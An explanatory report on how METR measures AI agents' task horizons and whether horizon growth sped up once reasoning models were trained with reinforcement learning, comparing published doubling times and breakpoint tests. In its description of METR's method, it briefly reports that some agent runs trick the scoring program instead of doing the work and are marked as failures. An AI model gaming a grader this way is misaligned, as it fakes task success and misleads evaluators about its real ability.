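# Whether AI task horizons began to grow faster when reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning

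## How a task horizon is measured, and how reasoning models are trained

An AI agent's task horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and faster among models released from 2024 onwards. By then AI companies had begun to use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make models reason at length before they answer. The question is whether progress really sped up and, if so, whether this training caused it.

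Most benchmarks are of little help in measuring progress over many years. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually of similar difficulty, so early models score near zero and later ones score near the maximum, after which further progress can't be measured. In episode 47 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, the METR researcher David Rein said that people used to compare a 2017 model's results on simple problems with a 2025 model's results on hard ones and judge the difference by eye. METR wanted one scale that covered both simple and hard problems, and chose the time a task takes a person.

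### From tasks to a horizon

The procedure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with a collection of software tasks. A competent outsider can do each task using only the instructions and files supplied, and a program scores the result. Rein gave several reasons for choosing software: the dangers METR worries about most involve programming, cybersecurity and AI research, developers concentrate their own efforts in those areas, and code is much easier to check automatically than, say, fiction.

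The first suite, TH1 (March 2025), had 170 tasks from three sources. In January 2026, METR replaced it with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Most of the increase came from HCAST, METR's main set of software tasks. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Source of tasks | Human time per task | TH1 | TH1.1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single steps of software work) | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 | Say which of four files is a shell script |
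| HCAST (general software, security and machine learning) | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 | Write a script that converts data between two formats, inferring the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 8 hours | 7 | 5 | Repair a language model whose internal word representations have the wrong order |

A third suite, TH2, followed in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

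Next, METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, and METR pays them bonuses for success and for speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people need one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about two and a half hours, while the ordinary average is more than three and a half. Human completion times have a long upper tail, and the geometric mean keeps one slow worker from dominating the result. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that using the ordinary average would make task lengths about 25% longer.

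The mean excludes failed attempts. People made 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in TH1, and 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because many of them reflected boredom, a missing skill or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early. Every RE-Bench task instead counts as eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score that people reached in about that time. Where METR had no successful human time for a task, its researchers estimated the length themselves.

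The people timed on these tasks are also unfamiliar with the code. When METR gave outside contractors a few real issues from one of its own code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour" task is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

Then the AI agent attempts the same tasks. The agent is a language model plus a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands and returns the output until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task. The later practice is six runs, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and mark those as failures.

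Passes and failures at many task lengths still have to become one number. For this METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task in a family of n near-identical tasks by 1/√n so that large families don't dominate the fit. The method borrows from the theory of human testing, in which test designers usually estimate a question's difficulty from people's answers. METR instead fixes difficulty in advance as the logarithm of human time, so one agent's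 horizon does not depend on which other agents took the test.

Take OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as an example. In its report on a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. The function σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is ln 4, or about 1.39. Going from 26 minutes to 137 takes 2.4 doublings, so β is 1.39/2.4, or about 0.58 per doubling of task length. (METR's formula uses natural logarithms, which makes β about 0.83 but gives the same curve.) An eight-hour task is 1.8 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so the predicted chance of success is σ(−0.58 × 1.8), or about 0.26.

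By this curve, GPT-5 should complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks and fail about a third of one-hour tasks. Success declines gradually as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. That rate is an average across tasks, and individual tasks of similar length can differ widely. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

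The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts 80% success. On TH1 it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The two horizons are not independent measurements, because a curve with two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately. METR points out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at very long tasks, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. Similar growth at 50% and 80% is therefore weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would provide.

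METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples task families, tasks and runs from its own data, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. For GPT-5 on TH1, the 95% interval ran from 68 to 281 minutes. On TH1.1, the estimate for the same model moved to 214 minutes. Individual horizons are evidently rough. Comparisons between models are firmer because all the agents face the same tasks, so an easy selection of tasks raises every horizon together. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any single point on it.

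METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of frontier models' horizons against their release dates. A frontier model is one that scored higher at release than all earlier models. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which is how long the fitted horizon takes to double.

### What a horizon does not measure

GPT-5's task horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes describes the difficulty of the work it can do, not how long it can work alone. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in stages. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier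 ones.

A horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs an agent can do. An agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot do everything an employee does in a day, because the employee knows the project, deals with other people, and produces much work that has no automatic score. Horizons also vary greatly by subject. METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

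Even within software, a two-hour horizon does not mean that people can safely hand a model every task under two hours. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. GPT-5's curve reaches 98% at tasks of little over a minute. That figure is unreliable because the suite has too few tasks to pin down success rates that high, but the gap between a minute and two hours gives an idea of how much the horizon depends on the success rate required.

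The research group Epoch AI produces a second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by combining a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score while estimating each benchmark's difficulty. The ECI is not expressed in human time, but it draws on a much wider range of tests than METR's suite, so it offers a check on whether a speed-up is specific to METR's tasks.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

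Language models are first pretrained on a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual continuation more probable. After trillions of such predictions, the weights encode a great deal of knowledge, including knowledge of programming. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to complete tasks.

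For years, the most dependable way to improve a model was a larger pretraining run. Kwa and colleagues cite at least a 10,000-fold rise in the computation used to train leading models since OpenAI released GPT-2, the earliest model on METR's chart, in 2019. Pretraining remained a source of progress after developers began training reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so it is a possible alternative explanation for any later speed-up.

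Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks starts with a model that already has some ability. The developer gives it a problem whose answer a program can verify, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a function that must pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts and does not need to be shown a correct solution. In a simple version of the method, each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so if three of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.375. The training program then changes the model's weights to make the three successful attempts more probable, in proportion to the 0.625 by which their rewards exceed the average, and the five failed attempts less probable, in proportion to the 0.375 by which theirs fall below it.

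However, if all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and pretraining strongly affects which problems those are. A better base model can sometimes solve harder problems, which makes them usable for reinforcement learning. This is one reason the contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning are hard to separate.

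A reasoning model is a model that writes a long chain of thought, or written working, before it answers, and that has been given this training. The check may cover only the final answer, but the update reinforces the whole attempt, including habits such as trying a second approach or going back over a calculation. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was the first widely released model of this kind. Long chains of thought also take more inference compute, which is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. A reasoning model can score higher because its weights are better, because it uses more inference compute on each problem, or both.

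In agentic reinforcement learning, an attempt consists of many actions with tools. The model might receive a code repository with a known bug, read files, run the program, edit it and run it again, then receive a reward if the tests pass. METR's own tasks have a very similar format. METR acknowledges that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so evaluators who want gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities have to build more realistic ones than AI companies build for training. Newsroom America attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, and describes it as harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction.

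### Why agentic training should lengthen horizons

The simplest argument concerns compounding errors. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 and cannot recover from a mistake has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. Halving its error rate per step, from 1% to 0.5%, doubles that horizon to 138 steps, and practice on long chains of actions trains an agent to make fewer errors. This model is too crude to describe real agents. If step count rose in proportion to human time, GPT-5's 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, well above the 26 minutes that METR measured. Tasks of equal length differ in kind, and agents sometimes recover from mistakes.

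Kwa and colleagues saw one of the clearest changes in how agents recover from mistakes. They sorted failed runs by cause, 31 from a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 from o1, the full successor to o1-preview. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that did not work, and o1 did so twice. However, o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, and its failures came from harder tasks, so the two samples are not strictly comparable. One would still expect less pointless repetition after training that rewards only attempts that reach the end.

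Kwa and colleagues suggested that training with reinforcement learning could explain the faster growth since 2024. Such training might lengthen horizons more per unit of computation than pretraining does, in which case growth would stay faster than the old trend (a bend, or lasting change of slope). Or companies might have picked the easy gains first, in which case horizons would jump once and growth would then slow again. The researchers thought continued faster growth was more likely. They already had the 2024 and early 2025 results when they wrote this, so their explanation of the speed-up to that point is a hypothesis fitted to known data, and only their expectations for later models were a forecast.

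## Published doubling times, from seven months to about four

METR fits its trend line by ordinary least squares, the method that makes the squared vertical distances from the points to the line as small as possible. With horizons in base-2 logarithms, the line is:

log₂ h = a + b × d

When the base-2 logarithm of the horizon is plotted against release date in days, the slope of the fitted line is the number of doublings per day, and the doubling time is one divided by that slope. A slope of 0.0047 gives a doubling time of about 212 days, or seven months, and horizons grow about 3.3-fold each year. With a doubling time of 131 days, they grow 6.9-fold each year. From the same starting point, horizons growing at the faster rate are more than four times as long after two years.

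In a least-squares fit, a model's influence on the slope is proportional to how far its release date is from the average release date. The earliest and latest models in the window therefore affect the slope most, and moving the start of the window by a few months can change the estimated doubling time a lot.

### Estimates from March 2025 to January 2026

In exploratory work at METR, Kwa and colleagues measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 only on the longer tasks (HCAST and RE-Bench) and found that horizons doubled about every six months. Without the two models from 2023, both versions of GPT-4, the doubling time fell to about three months. The researchers concluded that extrapolating from such a short period would not be robust. They wrote the very short SWAA tasks to put GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the same scale and extend the trend back to 2019.

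The resulting paper, published in March 2025, covered 11 frontier models and gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. The horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025. For models from 2024 alone, the doubling time was about 104 days. Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in this recent trend, because only six models dated from 2024 or early 2025. Their caution was justified, since a revision of the paper changed the figure for 2024 models to 143 days, while the figure for the whole period fell only from 212 to 207.

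The straight line accounts for at least 96% of the variation in log horizon over the whole period (R² ≥ 0.96). But the data span more than ten doublings, so almost any rising line through them would have a high R². A good fit over six years is therefore weak evidence about whether horizons grew faster in the last year.

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, and METR measured their horizons at 92 and 78 minutes. The previous best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released less than two months earlier, had reached 54 minutes. In the revised paper, Kwa and colleagues report that o3 lies above the long-run trend with p = 0.006. If the old trend still held, a model would land that far from it only about six times in a thousand. They took this as a sign that growth in 2024 and early 2025 may have been faster. A single high point could also be a one-time jump, and they left a formal test for a change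 in the growth rate to later work.

After GPT-5 was released in August 2025, a forecaster outside METR split the record by year and put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The apparent acceleration is based on very few models in each year. Measuring only from o1 to GPT-5 also gives 135 days. The forecaster thought that o3 alone might account for the speed-up, with growth since then closer to the historical rate, and expected doubling times of about 170 days over the following two years.

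The doubling time of 185 days for 2024 is also much longer than the 104 days that Kwa and colleagues first reported for models from the same year. The choice of starting model can explain most of the gap. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes and o1, thirteen months later, had a horizon of 39 minutes, which works out to one doubling every 180 days. Starting instead from Claude 3 Opus, which came out in March 2024 and had a horizon of 6.4 minutes, gives one doubling every 106 days. Claude 3 Opus was not a frontier model on this measure, since the older GPT-4 version had a longer horizon, so there is a decent case for the longer doubling time.

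In January 2026 METR published TH1.1, which has more long tasks than TH1. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on TH1 to 131 on TH1.1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, gives METR's TH1.1 intervals as 107 to 161 days since 2023 and 162 to 223 days for 2019 to 2025, where the estimate is 196. METR's published TH1.1 results start with GPT-4, so the 2019 to 2025 trend still relies on TH1 for the three oldest models. These figures alone don't show how much of the drop from 165 to 131 days came from the change of tasks.

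| Published | Suite | Models released | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | TH1 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 | 171–249 |
| March 2025 | TH1 | 2024 | 104 (later 143) | none given |
| Revised paper, with o3 | TH1 | 2019 to April 2025 | 207 | 166–240 |
| August 2025 | TH1 | 2025 | 135 | none given |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 | 162–223 |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | 2023 to 2025 | 131 | 107–161 |

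These six rows mostly describe the same data points, so they should not be treated as separate findings. Five of them include the models of 2024, and the period since 2023 lies entirely inside the period since 2019. If METR's tasks happened to overstate the abilities of the late-2024 models, all five estimates would be off in a related way. Between the first row and the last, the new evidence is about four record-setting models and a revised set of tasks. With this much overlap, we would expect the estimates to largely agree even if the apparent speed-up were noise.

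The intervals also leave out uncertainty from the choice of models, because METR resamples tasks and runs but keeps the list of models fixed. If a company had skipped a release or delayed it by three months, the slope would have changed. This omission is fairly harmless over the full six years, because tasks and runs still contributed most of the uncertainty when Kwa and colleagues resampled the models as well. It matters much more over two years, with only a handful of models, so it doesn't mean much that the two TH1.1 intervals just fail to overlap (161 days against 162).

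*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the 131-day doubling time, on the grounds that it better reflects the period in which developers have applied frontier systems to research. That choice is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but it means that its model assumes the faster trend from the start.

### How much the endpoints matter

The table below lists each model that has set a new record since 2023, with the time horizon METR measured for it. The TH1 values are the ones METR first published where possible, and METR's later re-estimates differ by a minute or two.

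| Model | Released | TH1 horizon | TH1.1 horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 4 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 min | 6 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 min | 11 min |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 min | 19 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 29 min | 20 min |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 min | 38 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 54 min | 60 min |
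| o3 | April 2025 | 92 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 min | 214 min |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | – | 237 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | 394 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | – | likely at least 16 h |

The doubling time implied by any two models in the table is the number of days between their releases divided by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their horizons. o3 was released 132 days after o1, and the TH1 horizon grew from 39 to 92 minutes, or 1.24 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 107 days. The same calculation gives 197 days from o3 to GPT-5 and 101 days from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5.

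The pattern within the year depends on the suite, even though the models are identical, so conclusions drawn from TH1 alone were not safe. On TH1, growth appeared in August 2025 to have fallen back to nearly the old seven-month pace after o3, but by the end of November it appeared never to have slowed. On TH1.1, the same three steps take 79, 137 and 188 days per doubling, which looks like a steady slowdown. Over the whole stretch from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, the two suites nearly agree, at 123 days per doubling on TH1 and 115 on TH1.1.

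A small correction to a single model's time horizon can change the apparent trend. According to a contributor to *tdko's shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread, GPT-5 could have reached 161 minutes on TH1 without spurious failures, which do not reflect the model's ability. With that value, the doubling time from o3 to GPT-5 falls from 197 days to 140, and the doubling time from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 rises from 101 days to 129. The apparent slowdown and recovery mostly disappear. The adjustment of 24 minutes is well inside METR's interval for GPT-5.

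The same contributor objected to comparing Anthropic's models with OpenAI's at all. This matters for the last step, which crosses from one company to the other. OpenAI's own next entry, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, came out in the same month as Claude Opus 4.5 and improved on GPT-5 so little that the implied doubling time is more than 300 days. I would not read a slowdown at OpenAI into that, any more than

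 a speed-up at Anthropic into the jump to Claude Opus 4.5, since both rest on one release.

Release dates also make short-run doubling times somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, about two weeks after releasing o1, but did not release it until April. If o3 were dated to December, growth from o1 to o3 would look almost vertical, and growth from o3 to GPT-5 would then slow to one doubling about every 400 days. METR uses the April date, which is better because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had previewed. Even so, a company's decision about when to release a model can change a short-run doubling time by a factor of two.

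A line fitted through many points is less sensitive to any one of them than a line through two, but the choice of starting model still affects the result. On TH1.1, a least-squares line through the ten record-holders from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 has a doubling time of about 102 days, or a little over three months. Adding just GPT-4 at the beginning raises it to about 137 days, or four and a half months, close to METR's own figure of 131 days.

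GPT-4 has this effect because the TH1.1 horizon grew by only about half in the fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then more than fiftyfold in the next eighteen. A window that starts in 2023 averages these two periods. Moving the start to mid-2024 excludes the slow period, and is almost exactly the choice that makes growth look fastest. Analysts who chose a 2024 start after seeing the data were bound to find a steep slope, but the rise since then is too large and sustained to result only from that choice.

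### Lost precision in early 2026

The horizons of the best models became much less certain once those models began to solve most of the longest tasks in the suite. This limited how much the additional models helped in estimating the recent trend.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, describes the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the top is more than twelve times the bottom. Five months before Opus 4.6 was released, METR (2025) had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.1 at 1 hour 45 minutes, with an interval of 50 to 195 minutes, where the top is about four times the bottom.

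To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs shorter tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. That left few clear failures to show where the success curve falls, so the estimated horizon rises sharply when a resample omits some of them. This is why the interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it. Cotra points out that the human times for long tasks are also more likely than those for shorter tasks to be guesses instead of measurements.

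This makes short-run growth rates very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes. If Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, the doubling time was about two months. If it is 5.3 hours, there was no growth, and if it is 66 hours, the doubling time was about three weeks. This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because errors in the tasks used for both models would tend to shift their estimates in the same direction. However, the range is still far too wide to distinguish a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one.

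On March 3, 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages steep curves when fitting a model's success rate. Kwa and colleagues had varied the penalty's strength on TH1 and found that it hardly affected the long-term trend. The penalty can matter more for a model that passes most of the suite's tasks, because a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and there are few failures to constrain the fit.

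In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimating its horizon at "likely at least 16 hours" and warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. The model appeared twelve months after o3, which had a horizon of 92 minutes. By simple extrapolation, growth from 92 minutes to 16 hours would take twelve months if the horizon doubled every three and a half months, roughly the pace in the year before o3, and two years if it doubled every seven months. The result therefore favours the faster rate over this period. This comparison needs only a lower bound on the model's horizon, although that bound is itself uncertain.

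Cotra's own forecasts show how much the choice between the two trends mattered. In January 2026 she reasoned that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster. By early March she thought that far too low and guessed more than 100 hours, though she doubted METR could build tasks to measure a horizon that long. She gave little weight to the exact estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and more to the number of long tasks it could solve and to other examples of agents completing well-specified projects that would take people weeks.

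People fitting a trend usually leave out models whose horizons are too long for the suite to measure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, follows METR's rule and omits models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. It also resamples the models, so its bands include uncertainty about releases, which METR's intervals omit, but not uncertainty about tasks.

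The rule is sensible, but it removes models because their horizons are high, so a model near the limit stays in the fit if its estimate happens to be low and drops out if it happens to be high. That tends to flatten the recent end of the fitted line. The rule also discards the latest evidence on whether the faster growth was lasting. In May 2026, METR also listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models with no published horizon. The TH1.1 results for 2026 models were enough to show that horizons were still rising quickly, but not to estimate the doubling time precisely.

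## Statistical tests for a change in the trend

The slope of a line fitted to data since 2024 depends heavily on the starting date, so a steeper slope is not enough to show that the growth rate changed. A better test fits several shapes to the full record and checks whether any of them fits better than a single straight line by more than its extra flexibility would explain. METR's method does not assume any of these shapes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates are not used to estimate horizons, so the exponential growth on METR's chart comes from the data.

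Five shapes matter most. In the table, y is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon and d is the release date.

| Shape | Formula | Free numbers | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | y = a + bd | 2 | The doubling time never changes |
| Two lines joined at a breakpoint | y = a + bd + c × max(0, d − d₀) | 4 | The doubling time changes at date d₀ and stays changed |
| One-time jump | y = a + bd, plus J from date d₀ onwards | 4 | Horizons rise once by a factor of 2ᴶ, then the old doubling time resumes |
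| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | y = a₁ + b₁d for one group, a₂ + b₂d for the other | 4 | Reasoning models can differ in level, in slope or in both |
| Smooth upward curve | for example, y = a + bd + cd² | 3 | The doubling time shortens gradually, with no special date |

Using models released up to March 2025, METR compared its exponential trend with linear growth and with hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Both alternatives fitted much worse. The comparison is not much help in deciding whether the trend changed, because it included no curve with a breakpoint or a jump and ended before most reasoning models came out.

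### How to choose between shapes

A shape with more free numbers can nearly always get closer to the points. With a breakpoint, for instance, an analyst can bend the end of the line to pass exactly through the latest model. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets a price on this flexibility:

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of models, k is the number of free numbers in the shape, and RSS is the residual sum of squares, which a least-squares fit minimizes. A lower score is better. Each extra free number adds ln n to the score, so it is worth including only if it improves the fit by at least that much. The related Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 per free number instead, which is a smaller penalty when there are eight or more models.

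The alternative is to fit each shape to the earlier releases only and see how far its forecasts miss the later ones. This method needs no explicit penalty for complexity, because a shape that is too flexible fits the noise in the early data and then forecasts badly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) ran a simple version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI. They fitted a line to the best scores up to the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the best scores over the following year. They deliberately chose the least favourable date for a straight line, just before the first reasoning models.

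### Searching for a breakpoint

An analyst outside METR used BIC to compare a single line with two joined lines, fitted to the models that set records on METR's measure. The two lines scored better. To check whether this depended on a few models, the analyst repeated the comparison a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the models, and two lines still scored better. Another outside analyst used AIC and added a quadratic curve to the comparison. The curve scored much better than the single line, and two joined lines scored better still.

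Some readers of the first analysis questioned its use of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). One asked whether a more flexible model would always score better, but BIC penalises each free parameter, so the extra flexibility has to improve the fit enough to offset the penalty. Another thought BIC was an arbitrary way to favour simple models. This reader preferred to set the odds in advance, such as four to one for a single line over a line with a break, and then update them by how much more probable the data are under one model than the other.

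Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests for a change in the trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the 17 models that set a record on it between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates and kept the one with the smallest residual sum of squares, April 8, 2024. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. BIC, for which lower is better, was 50.4 for one line and 47.0 for two.

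These scores imply that adding the breakpoint reduced the residual sum of squares by about 42%, which lowers the first term of BIC by about 9.2. The penalty for the two extra free parameters is 2 × ln 17, or 5.7, so the model with the breakpoint has a BIC about 3.5 lower. Epoch AI converts this difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7 (the match with the penalty is a coincidence), so the data are about 5.7 times as probable under two lines as under one. Someone who began at four to one against a break would end at 1.4 to one in favour, or a probability of about 59%, which is much less decisive than the chart suggests.

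Even this lead of 3.4 may overstate the evidence for a break, because BIC counts the break date as one ordinary parameter. The date is chosen by searching thousands of candidates for the best fit, so it can fit more noise than an ordinary coefficient can. Counting the date as two parameters would shrink the lead to 0.6, and counting it as three would reverse it.

Ho and colleagues measured how often a breakpoint search detects an acceleration when there was none. They generated artificial scores for models that improved at a constant rate, fitted two lines, and counted an acceleration whenever the second slope exceeded the first by more than a set ratio. The search detected an acceleration in 38% of these simulations on average, and in between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At a false-positive rate of 38%, detecting an acceleration would multiply the odds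 that one occurred by at most 2.6, even if the search never missed a real one.

On real data, the same search put the break in April 2024 and the speed-up at 1.95 times, just short of the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues set. They call their method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look. They did not use BIC, so their false-alarm rate doesn't apply directly to the analyses that did. The analysts who used BIC did not publish a false-alarm rate.

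### How well the data fix the date

A reader with long experience of this kind of regression warned that the position of the hinge is not robust, especially when the two slopes are similar, and expected it to move by several months when models were removed from the data. The first outside analyst then calculated the distribution of the hinge date across the reduced datasets. The median was 2024.31, or late April 2024, and half of the estimates fell between late February and early May. The 5th and 95th percentiles were 2023.00 and 2024.36, so the date could hardly be later than mid-May 2024, but it could be more than a year earlier.

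The tight cluster of estimates in spring 2024 makes the date look more precise than it is. No model set a record on TH1.1 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, so the estimated date is only where two fitted lines cross, in a period with no new records to show a change. The reduced datasets also share most of their models. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on any small group of models, but this is weaker evidence than replication on new data.

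Other estimates are less consistent. For the ECI, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the slope after the break is 1.3 to 3.1 times the slope before it. When Epoch AI fitted METR's horizons, it put the break in October 2024, about six months later than the outside analysts did for the same measure, and found a speed-up of only 40%. The release of o1-preview fell between the April and October dates, so even if there was a break, the uncertainty about its date matters for identifying the cause.

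An uncertain break date also makes the later slope less certain. *TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge research experiments compared with human experts, shows this for a different measure, whose trend had a break in December 2025. The 95% interval for the doubling time after the break is 2.3 to 4.8 months if the date is held fixed, but 1.7 to 5.0 months if the date is re-estimated in every resample. METR's interval for the trend since 2023 uses a fixed starting date, so it leaves out this source of uncertainty.

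### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough test so far relies on forecasting. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of ability:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's TH1.1 horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems

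Two of the eight curves were the single line and the pair of separate lines for reasoning and other models. A third was a line with at most one breakpoint, with BIC used to decide whether to include the breakpoint. The other five curved upwards. From slowest to fastest, they were a line with a logarithmic boost, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. Because the horizon was on a log scale, the exponential means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

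Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways, in case the result depended on which models were included. The first used only models that set a record at release. The second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third used the best score to date on each day, and the fourth drew straight lines between successive records, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

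For each dataset, Epoch AI fitted every curve to the early data, forecast the later scores, then added one observation and repeated the process. For METR's horizons, the first fit used data up to January 2024. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit, which was long enough to be a real forecast but still left some data to check it against.

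Finally, Epoch AI tested how stable the ranking was by dropping one model at a time, or a continuous tenth of the daily data, and ranking the curves again. A curve stayed in the group of best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The broad conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data. But on each measure, several of the upward curves gave forecasts almost as good, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The study is much better evidence against a single line than for any particular alternative.

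WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single line forecast it best. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch AI also notes that the WeirdML record includes only about a year of models from before reasoning models, which leaves little chance of detecting a break. I would give this null result little weight as evidence against a speed-up in task horizons. It is still a reason not to assume that the speed-up extends to every kind of task, particularly as the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics.

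Two features of the design favor the separate lines. First, none of the eight curves was a pure jump, in which reasoning models start higher but improve at the old rate. Separate lines can take that form and many others, so their win does not show that a change in slope was needed. Second, only the separate lines use labels showing which models are reasoning models. Almost every record since late 2024 belongs to a reasoning model, so these labels act much like a break date chosen with hindsight.

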